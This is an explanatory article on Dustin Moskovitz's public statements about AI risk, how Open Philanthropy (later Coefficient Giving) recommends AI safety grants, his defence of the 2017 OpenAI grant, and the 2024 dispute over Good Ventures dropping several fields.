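# Dustin Moskovitz's public statements on AI risk and Open Philanthropy's AI funding

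## Who pays, who recommends, and what Moskovitz has said about AI risk

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which makes project-management software. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds and pays out the money. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, looks for things to spend it on, including AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on a very large scale. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped the couple give over $4 billion so far, and that it first supported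 AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy is also the largest funder of organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Moskovitz has answered questions and critics under his own name on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, and much of what he has said about his giving is in short comments there.

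The couple could have hired their own foundation staff, but they wanted the research to be available to other donors too, Tuna explained in a 2026 conversation with Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society. For most of its history, though, Open Philanthropy worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures had no full-time employees when it reported its 2023 giving, which consisted of $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended and around $4 million in other grants. The two organisations' leadership is not fully separate either, since Moskovitz and Tuna were both founding members of Open Philanthropy's board, and Tuna chairs it.

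### The path of a grant

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, makes a convenient case to follow. Nick Beckstead investigated it for Open Philanthropy in 2021, and Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million. A further $10.7 million over 18 months came later. That grant appears on the website of Open Philanthropy, which recommended it, and in nearly the same words on the website of Good Ventures. (The records of the 2021 support don't quite match. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling $8.79 million, perhaps because another payer covered the rest, or because one of the records is out of date.)

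Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how such a grant is now made, which differs only in detail from the older process. A staff investigator talks to the potential grantee and, if the idea looks promising, writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. The aim is to find out, before the grantee has put in much work, whether anyone senior would support the grant. The full investigation usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. It covers what the group would do with the money, how it would use larger or smaller sums, and what might go wrong. The investigator then writes a fuller case for senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two.

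Their approval is conditional. The organisation then formally recommends the grant to the payer, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation or an intermediary such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The payer runs its legal checks and makes the final decision. For American nonprofits other than universities, the median wait from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days.

The payer can legally refuse a recommended grant but almost never does. Of the first 3,500 or so grants that Open Philanthropy formally recommended, over 99.5% went ahead, and most of the rest were cancelled at the grantee's request. That rate can mislead, because it counts only the grants that staff chose to recommend. If donors make clear that they don't want to fund some kind of work, staff will stop recommending it and the approval rate won't change. Good Ventures withdrew from several fields in 2024, and Coefficient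 Giving still reports the same 99.5%.

The number of people inside the organisation who must agree to a grant has fallen over the years. In the very early days, chief executive Alexander Berger recalled, approval meant an email to Tuna. His *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) is the fullest public account of how the couple and the staff divide the work. By 2016 each grant needed the sign-off of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder then running Open Philanthropy. In a March 2017 post, Open Philanthropy described a looser "50/40/10 rule" for its program officers, who each run a field. Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The officer could make the last 10% of grants on their own judgment, after some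 basic checks. The copy of the post now online, Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, replaces the two names in the rule with "senior staff".

By 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from just one person besides the investigator, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, staff approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute for AI safety.

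None of these rules required Moskovitz's signature. When one of the couple had a formal role in individual grants, it was Tuna. But Berger wrote in March 2024 that the couple's day-to-day involvement had "ebbed and flowed over time" and was then rising, especially Tuna's. Some decisions that staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. He presented this as a change of degree, writing that Open Philanthropy had only ever recommended grants and did "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources".

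Moskovitz described the same arrangement from the donor's side in an EA Forum exchange about whether the movement's members should have a vote on grants. He told Berger that his interest in the idea was partly selfish, because he disliked having the responsibility, even when he was largely deferring it to Berger, "which itself is a decision". That seems right, since everyone involved knows that a donor who defers can stop deferring.

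### Splitting the money between causes

By Moskovitz's account, the couple have stayed involved in deciding how much money each broad cause gets. In a comment after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he called this one of the few decisions that "the 4 of us" had always made together. He named Tuna as one of the four, and the other two were presumably Berger and Karnofsky, who were co-chief executives when FTX collapsed.

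Dividing money between causes is a different kind of choice from picking grants. Judging whether Redwood would use $10.7 million well requires knowing the field, and Open Philanthropy employs people who know it. Weighing a child saved from malaria against a small cut in the chance of a global catastrophe depends partly on evidence but also on values, and on questions of values a specialist has no obvious claim to overrule the people whose money it is. The division also limits the total that hundreds of grants can add up to, without determining which grants are made.

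The best-documented case began at the end of 2022, when Open Philanthropy's staff set out to advise the couple on dividing the money between two portfolios: Global Health and Wellbeing, which covers causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare, and Global Catastrophic Risks, which covers AI and pandemics. Two shocks had upset the old plan. Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by roughly half during 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. The FTX Future Fund, through which FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried had become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, had also collapsed along with the exchange.

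The loss of the Future Fund mattered because Open Philanthropy assumes that grantmaking has diminishing returns. Where it lacks clear data, it assumes that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of total spending *F*. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, so halving *F* doubles it. Staff had expected the Future Fund to grant tens of billions of dollars eventually. Without it, they cut their forecast of future spending on catastrophic risks by more than half, which more than doubled their estimate of what an extra dollar would achieve there. Berger admitted that the earlier forecast had been very wrong. In that sense, part of the apparent gain from spending more was the correction of an old mistake, since the FTX money was never going to arrive.

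The fall in assets also favored shifting funding from global health toward catastrophic risks. Most health grants are close to the minimum cost-effectiveness that Open Philanthropy accepts, so raising that bar slightly rules out many of them. Grants against catastrophic risks vary more in cost-effectiveness, and the best are well above the bar. The staff concluded that they should aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided that enough grants cleared a bar they had also raised. They also concluded that they should cut donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year.

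### His view of AI risk

Moskovitz's opinions on AI can't be inferred from Open Philanthropy's research, or vice versa. Introducing a collection of its staff's writings on AI in October 2024, Open Philanthropy warned that it had no "institutional view" and that staff and grantees often disagreed. But looking back on fourteen years of giving, Moskovitz credited one of those staff, Karnofsky, with steering the couple towards AI and farm animal welfare, areas that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, within 20 years.

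Moskovitz also states his own position most briefly in the comment about "the 4 of us". He was replying to a commenter whose account of Berger's views he thought oversimplified. He wrote that the couple and their advisers were underfunding work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers) "even without longtermism math". Longtermism is the view that the enormous number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The "math" is multiplying a small reduction in the chance of extinction by all those future lives, which makes nearly any such reduction look well worth the money. Moskovitz was saying that his conclusion did not depend on that calculation.

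Similarly, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. Berger said this was because AI and engineered pandemics could threaten many people in the near future.

Only one of Moskovitz's reasons was about AI itself. Over the previous five years or so, he had come to expect powerful AI sooner. He also cited the disappearance of the Future Fund and the fact that the couple had not spent their full theoretical budget the year before. So "underfunding" was in good part a claim about how much money the field had, and someone with moderate views about the danger could have agreed with it. He gave no probability of catastrophe and no date, but he did call the need for people like Karnofsky "urgent" in early 2023, when Karnofsky moved towards working on AI risk directly.

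Later that year the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many leading researchers signed it. Berger counted the statement among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees but did not say whether Moskovitz had signed it. Funding the group that organised a statement is weaker evidence of a donor's opinion than signing it would be, particularly when staff choose the grantees. Berger also cited an essay Moskovitz posted in February 2024 as a sign that Moskovitz was thinking more about philanthropy and moral uncertainty, or how to act when unsure which ethical view is right.

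### Whether the money followed

Moskovitz predicted in the same post-FTX comment that spending on existential risk would rise. It did, but slowly at first, and the expansion in 2023 was more in hiring than in grants. Technical AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems safer, received $46 million in 2024. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, judged that pace too slow and attributed the delay to trouble hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. His explanation implies that the donors were willing to pay well before the staff were ready to spend, and it is easier to believe because he was criticising his own organisation.

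Coefficient Giving's reported commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) then rose from a combined $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million across this portfolio in August 2026 alone. Grant sizes vary widely. For June 2025, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists both $12,545 for a workshop on AI governance and $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI's possible effects. In 2026 staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, several times the grants that once made up all of its support from Open Philanthropy.

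Not all of this is the couple's money. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If AI grants had the same mix of donors as everything else, Good Ventures paid for about $280 million of the $351 million. That is a rough guess, since the mix probably differs by cause.

Coefficient Giving's share of funding for the whole field is harder to give, because there is no agreed total and the answer depends on whether one counts the safety teams inside AI companies and the government institutes that test AI models. Its lead over other philanthropic funders is clearer. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Even if all of it had gone to AI, Coefficient Giving's figure would be more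 than five times as large. Longview received early operating support from Open Philanthropy.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far Moskovitz personally pushed for the acceleration. In March 2025 Berger still called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk. A year later he described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate their giving". That eagerness covered every cause, and Berger gave several reasons of his own for moving faster on AI. His main reason was that people who expected powerful AI soon had been making better predictions than he had. He had initially doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Judging by his comment after FTX, Moskovitz had by then been shortening his timelines for years.

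## The 2017 grant to OpenAI and his defence of it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory founded two years earlier. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

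Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that it was mainly paying for a relationship with OpenAI. It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It named only two organisations in industry, OpenAI and DeepMind, that were openly trying to build transformative AI and employed top researchers, though it thought a third, Vicarious, might qualify. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events ten or more years away, so it preferred a close working relationship to a bet on one line of research. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week and planned to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic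 research.

Open Philanthropy disclosed considerable conflicts of interest. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers to pick out OpenAI and DeepMind. But it also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations, and its judgment that OpenAI would be important has held up well. It's harder to know whether friendship affected its opinion of OpenAI's leaders, whom it called "highly value-aligned with us".

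### The charge against the grant

OpenAI is now one of the companies racing to build advanced AI, and some people in effective altruism blame the grant for helping it. In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked EA Forum readers what would have happened without this grant and similar investments. One reader, Nick Laing, complained that the grant's defenders had left out the most important possible harm, speeding up the race. He thought even a 0.001% contribution to that speed-up could make the grant strongly net negative.

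AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had made. He would happily accept a 0.001% faster race if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment. But he added that the real speed-up was probably much more than 0.001%, which makes the tradeoff considerably less obvious than in his example.

Greenblatt was more concerned about people than money. He guessed that EA-motivated staff at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years. The main downside of the grant he could imagine was that it had served as an endorsement and encouraged such people to work there. He didn't hold the grant responsible for most of them, however, and thought their presence was probably good on balance. Laing replied that if the speed-up was anywhere near that large, the grant looked even worse to him.

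### What Moskovitz says would have happened instead

Moskovitz himself defended the grant in a different EA Forum thread, where someone had asked how Open Philanthropy used its board seat. The forum now shows his comments as anonymous, but an April 2024 copy of his user page lists them under his name. He wrote that he had reviewed some of the communications from around 2016 and discussed the grant with Karnofsky. He thought the critics were assuming that OpenAI might never have existed without the money, a possibility he put at "effectively 0%".

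He is surely right about that, since OpenAI had already spent $11.2 million in 2016, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. But another commenter pointed out that many critics are instead imagining an OpenAI that had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors. To this commenter, a board seat seemed like a lot to give up, which suggested that OpenAI could not have raised the funds on better terms.

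Moskovitz replied that seats for major backers are normal at that stage and that founders give up little by granting them. He remembered Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, making a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline. Open Philanthropy described the start of the talks a little differently. It said OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing the grant it eventually made. Both accounts could be true, and neither suggests that OpenAI was desperate and selling a seat to the highest bidder.

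Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. He thought the other early funders might instead have given more. When the commenter asked whether this meant the grant had basically no effect on acceleration, Moskovitz said yes. He even hoped that "we actually slowed acceleration by participating". He didn't explain how, but presumably he meant that the grant let OpenAI put off taking commercial money, and that commercial money is what sped up its work.

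Another commenter found this too reassuring. They argued that OpenAI had to achieve something impressive before Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and that without the grant it might have run out of money first. If an expensive experiment failed, for example, whether the researchers adjusted it and tried again might depend on how much money they had left.

The commenter offered a deliberately extreme model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, so $30 million buys 30 draws. For a lab with no other money, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. For a lab that can already afford *N* draws, the grant raises the chance of success by 0.99ᴺ times that amount. The gain is about 14 percentage points if the lab has $60 million from elsewhere, and practically zero if it has $1 billion.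 The commenter accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million.

Moskovitz said that OpenAI could "in theory" have drawn on up to $1 billion in grants from its original funders, including Elon Musk. OpenAI reported only about $131 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019, and Musk left the board in February 2018. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a summary of reporting by The Atlantic, describes OpenAI as urgently needing funds in 2017 as Musk withdrew. Two of its leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reportedly drew up a plan to auction rights to its future technology to governments. OpenAI says that it briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling advanced AI to any country. The reported auction plan suggests that OpenAI's leaders couldn't count on the $1 billion. Larger gifts from the original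 funders therefore look like a weak alternative, at least if they had to come from Musk.

Moskovitz gave a better answer when he asked why the commenter was treating the outcome as all or nothing. He argued that if the $30 million mattered, OpenAI without it would have had to raise $30 million at any valuation when its money ran out, to keep going until it had the more impressive model. It would not have needed $1 billion at that point, and investors ask for much less evidence before risking $30 million.

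He also disputed that it is so hard to get investors to fund this kind of research. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which was purely a research lab for most of its life, and had watched it raise many rounds of funding. It needed some smaller milestones along the way and someone who got excited about the story. When Vicarious later tried robotics, its small revenue made it less valuable to investors.

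Vicarious is a fair comparison, since Open Philanthropy had considered it alongside OpenAI and DeepMind. But it is one company, and labs that failed to raise money are less likely to come to mind. Vicarious could also sell shares. OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no valuation, so it could have raised money "at any valuation" only by setting up its for-profit company first. It probably could have done that, given who worked there, but it would then have gone commercial earlier and with less to show investors when it negotiated terms.

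### How much time the money bought

OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, so the first $10 million payment covered a little over four months of spending. In 2018 it spent $51.5 million, and the second payment covered 2.3 months. The 2019 filing gives expenses of only $3.3 million, but that figure is for the nonprofit alone, in the year that OpenAI created its for-profit company, so it is a poor guide to OpenAI's total spending. If the whole organisation kept spending at the 2018 rate, the third payment covered another 2.3 months. That would bring the total to just under nine months, or less if spending kept growing.

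Moskovitz's scenario depends on how much sooner OpenAI would have needed new investors without the grant. At the end of 2018, OpenAI had net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks of spending. Open Philanthropy had been due to pay $20 million by then. Without that money, OpenAI would have run out nearly five months earlier, assuming that it spent at the same rate and found no replacement. If the full $30 million had already arrived, the difference would be seven months. It may have arrived, because OpenAI's 2018 filing on ProPublica lists a $20 million pledge that a donor made in 2017 and OpenAI received in 2018. That is the amount Open Philanthropy would have had left to pay after a first payment, but OpenAI didn't name the donor.

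The grant's effect depends on what would have happened without it, so none of this means that it sped up AI by five or seven months. If another donor would have supplied the same amount, the grant made no difference to OpenAI's pace. If nobody would have, OpenAI would have had to cut its spending by about a third in 2017 and a fifth in 2018, so the grant sped it up. If OpenAI would instead have raised a much larger commercial round early, the grant slowed it down.

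Tax filings can't show which of these would have happened, but they do show that the grant made up about a quarter of all the contributions OpenAI reported for 2017 to 2019. Moskovitz's claim that the grant had no effect depends on OpenAI finding the money elsewhere, which is plausible but far from certain. His hope that the grant slowed things down requires more than replacement funding, because the modest $30 million round he described in his reply to the critic would only have kept OpenAI going at the same speed.

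His replies also address only money. If Greenblatt is right that the staff mattered more, Moskovitz could be entirely right about runway and still not have addressed the grant's largest effect.

### What the board seat achieved

Moskovitz was much less definite about the benefits. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He wasn't sure what he could legally share, and he noted that it's hard to establish what difference any one board member makes. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to positive changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them.

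Even if all this is true, it doesn't meet the test Open Philanthropy set for itself in 2017. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changes in its own thinking, with informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Moskovitz described in the thread what Karnofsky tried to do but gave no example of a decision that changed as a result. That is a serious gap in the defence, because Open Philanthropy had justified the grant by the partnership. Showing that OpenAI would have found the money anyway reduces the harm the grant can be blamed for without showing that the grant was useful.

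Karnofsky defended the grant on somewhat different grounds in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which a commenter quoted in the thread started by Remmelt. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He stressed that the grant offered a chance to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time.

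One commenter in that thread thought the grant had succeeded because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. Will Aldred later pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, while the amount used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 300-fold in four years. In any case, Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, two years before the promise. He cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff.

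Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Salter (2023), in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, noted that 500 employees were threatening to resign unless he returned. He returned within days. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI risk, wrote in the same thread that effective altruists seemed to have given Altman money and credibility without first having good reason to trust him.

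Moskovitz mentioned the episode in passing, in a comment on whether the movement could prevent its next scandal. He wrote that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a smoking gun, "as we've recently observed with sama" (Altman's online name). He did not say there whether the board had been right. If a majority of the directors couldn't remove Altman for good, one seat gave Open Philanthropy little hard power over OpenAI. Karnofsky's influence would have had to come mainly from persuasion, and the failed dismissal is weaker evidence about how well that worked.

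OpenAI has since brought back Christiano, one of the people in the 2017 disclosures, at a time when it had little need for a $30 million grant as an inducement. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI is adding him to the boards of both the company and its nonprofit.

### The commercial turn

Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, according to a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, part of which Jacobine (2026) reposted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The reposted passage gives no date for the break and doesn't quote him on it.

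By Moskovitz's own account, OpenAI would probably have turned commercial sooner without the grant, which helped keep it funded. OpenAI still created a for-profit company in 2019, while Karnofsky was on its board. Karnofsky may have argued against the move, or he may have thought it the least bad way to pay for the research. Moskovitz doesn't say which in his comments on the board seat.

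## The 2024 withdrawal from several fields and the argument over who decides

Open Philanthropy had proposed the OpenAI grant, which Moskovitz defended years later. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced its own decision to leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, to take on no new causes in the near term. Open Philanthropy's staff had to help explain the decision. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking, or less than $29 million a year at its 2023 rate of giving, and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing areas.

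Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast and that each new cause had taken more of its leaders' time and energy than planned. It wanted to concentrate on strategies where they felt "more bought in". It told the affected grantees that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

It also wrote that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger (2024) shared the news on the EA Forum on 14 June in *An update from Good Ventures* and apologised to grantees for the surprise. He confirmed in the comments that Good Ventures had not been deferring to Open Philanthropy this time. The decision's most persistent critic there was Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone runs LessWrong, the main website of the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA and is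 concerned with clear reasoning and AI risk. Habryka told Berger he was confident that staff could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" but thought "huge" was a judgment call.

### Which fields lost support

Good Ventures didn't publish a list. Berger named one example, research on whether digital minds (AI systems that might have interests of their own) matter morally. He described it as a possible new area that staff had been interested in exploring, so it wasn't strictly an exit.

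Readers worked out the other fields themselves. One commenter listed wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare and, less confidently, gene editing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, confirmed the animal welfare cuts in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). Much of its work over the previous 18 months had depended on Good Ventures' support for farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but its other projects in these fields had no secure funding. Habryka reported that Lightcone had also lost its funding, and Moskovitz's replies to him leave little doubt that he no longer wanted to fund rationalist community building.

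Later that year, in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, responded to Habryka's claim that it wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Muehlhauser thought the claim was far too strong, but he confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors instead. He thought the work lacked promising projects rather than money, since millions of dollars were available for it. Habryka replied that Muehlhauser's team probably never met many of the people who could do this work well, partly because of the team's own past choices.

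### Power without a controlling vote

Moskovitz spent hours answering people under Berger's post. His comments are now anonymous too, but his saved profile and other people's replies addressing him by name identify many of them as his.

Moskovitz argued that he had less formal power than his critics assumed. He wrote that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources" and that he had no structural control over Open Philanthropy. He said he would be happy to leave its board, or to enlarge it so that his vote, already not a controlling one, counted for less. He said the lack of alternatives was a problem only for the "weird" grants, since other donors were already helping to fund more conventional work.

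The other directors can outvote Moskovitz, but they can't make Good Ventures fund a grant. Staff tend not to recommend grants that no donor will fund, so the board never has to vote on them, and people who might have applied do something else.

So Moskovitz could have resigned from the board in June 2024 without changing what got funded. He more or less acknowledged this when someone asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. He called the question "inseparable from the lack of other donors", because staff had nobody else to ask to fund the grants.

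Moskovitz wanted to keep control of his own money. "But I do want agency over our grants," he wrote, and he objected to finding that he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". He had earlier described himself as largely deferring to Berger, but he now told Habryka that he had disagreed with the results too often to trust by default. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he wrote.

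That distrust helps explain why the cuts were so broad. Moskovitz wrote that they had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but his impression of a grant when it was made poorly predicted whether he would be unhappy with the results. If he couldn't identify the bad grants in advance and didn't trust the staff to do it for him, he could only drop whole categories. This position is coherent, but it's hard to reconcile with Berger's assurance that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures remained "deeply aligned", unless Berger was referring only to the other 95% of the money.

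Based on conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, one anonymous commenter suspected that at least some of those leaders, and not only the couple, didn't want to support the dropped areas. Nobody confirmed this. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working on these areas with a new funder, and Moskovitz agreed. The commenter then accepted that it was more open to such work than they had thought. Even if some leaders welcomed the exits, Good Ventures could still have made the decision.

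### Conviction, energy and "PR risk"

Moskovitz attributed the cuts mostly to limits on resources other than money. During the expansion, he wrote, "capital felt ~infinite and we assumed all the other inputs were ~infinite too". These included attention, energy, stress and political influence, and he found that nearly every cause took some of his own energy.

He gave two examples. The couple's work in national politics made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and was willing to accept the consequences. By contrast, he had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of work on chickens, cows or pigs, and nobody had convinced him. The sums were small, but similar small areas kept accumulating, and he would rather see "someone who actually feels strongly about that take the wheel". He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too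 much". When he pulled back, he looked for areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential".

Much of the thread was about how far "pain" meant bad publicity. Habryka had guessed that the couple had strong opinions about things that hurt their public reputation, "or are generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs". Moskovitz called this "basically right" and added that the costs fell on the EA movement as well. Digital minds research, he said, encouraged people to think that AI worries were about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films.

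Readers thought he meant that he had cut these fields to protect his reputation. Moskovitz then withdrew the affirmation, explaining that he had read the words after "or" as going beyond reputation. He complained that people kept "projecting 'PR risk' on to everything" and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. One commenter thought he had backtracked, which is understandable because the *Terminator* example is at least partly about public image.

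But reputation can't have been Moskovitz's only concern. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about EA in the previous year had concerned work that Good Ventures was going to keep funding, especially on AI risk. If he had mainly wanted to avoid bad press, it would have been odd to keep funding that work. His decision makes more sense if he was weighing the drawbacks of funding each field against his conviction, which was high for AI safety and low for insects. He didn't deny that reputation was one of the drawbacks, and wrote that he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise".

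The podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) revived the argument the following April. Habryka told the hosts, including Timothy Telleen-Lawton, that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said a project then had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

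When a LessWrong commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this reading, Habryka replied in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz had disputed particular misinterpretations but confirmed the reading in broad terms. The 2024 thread supports Habryka's account of the mechanism better than his account of the motive. Berger had already written that staff would face a higher bar for grants that could use up Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, but he didn't say that the bar was about reputation.

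### The dispute with the rationalists

Moskovitz objected more specifically to the rationalist community's habit of decoupling, which means judging an idea apart from its social associations and from who holds it. He agreed with the principle "spiritually" but not with how rationalists practised it. He thought it had become "a kind of purity test" that let in people with the most fringe opinions as long as they had at least one view that was both contrarian and true. He wrote that he couldn't control what norms the EA community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

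Some commenters connected this with Manifest, a forecasting conference held at Lightcone's venue that had drawn criticism over the racist views of some people there. One argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an EA one. Habryka thought Moskovitz had misunderstood decoupling. He wrote that rationalists don't dismiss someone's views on one topic because of their shunned opinions on another, but that this is very different from inviting everyone with such opinions "into the fold". He considered the community extremely selective about whom it respected.

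Habryka objected mainly to how the cuts were made. Good Ventures had described them as a move to fewer priorities, but based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others, he thought they were closer to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was supposed to be Good Ventures' priority, and still couldn't get a grant. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge Lightcone's effect on AI risk, or to judge it himself if he had time, and not to blacklist a whole community over a disagreement about how it should be run.

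Moskovitz answered that he lacked the time, and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He preferred "to leave potential value on the table", and he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, or the good it would do on average). Habryka was arguing that the work was worth funding. Moskovitz conceded much of this, but said he might still decline to fund it. A donor can reason this way about what he puts his name to, though an organisation dedicated to doing the most good could hardly do so about its own grants.

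Habryka also warned of chilling effects: people would avoid certain questions or statements for fear of losing money. Moskovitz trusted Habryka's sense of how Open Philanthropy's employees felt and accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to mitigate it. As far as he knew, nobody had been fired over the disagreement, and many employees still agreed with Habryka.

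Moskovitz probably made this worse by declining to explain individual decisions. He said that "additional information is used as additional attack surface", meaning attacks from within EA. Cautious people who don't know where the limits are will stay well within them. His silence also made it harder for other donors to step in, which both he and Berger wanted them to do. Donors reading the announcements would have learned of only one field that needed money, digital minds.

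Finally, Habryka argued that Good Ventures was cutting the work that had attracted other donors. He named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. He believed that unusual research, such as work on wild animal suffering and uploading minds to computers, was a major reason they got involved, and that Open Philanthropy had successfully supported some of it. Moskovitz found it counterintuitive that the three would not have been involved without Open Philanthropy, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He had also seen the movement become less appealing to other funders as his own giving spread into more fields, and he believed the two were related.

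Neither offered much evidence. Habryka's claim is easier to check, because one could ask the three donors what drew them in, whereas donors who stayed away because EA seemed too strange are harder to find.

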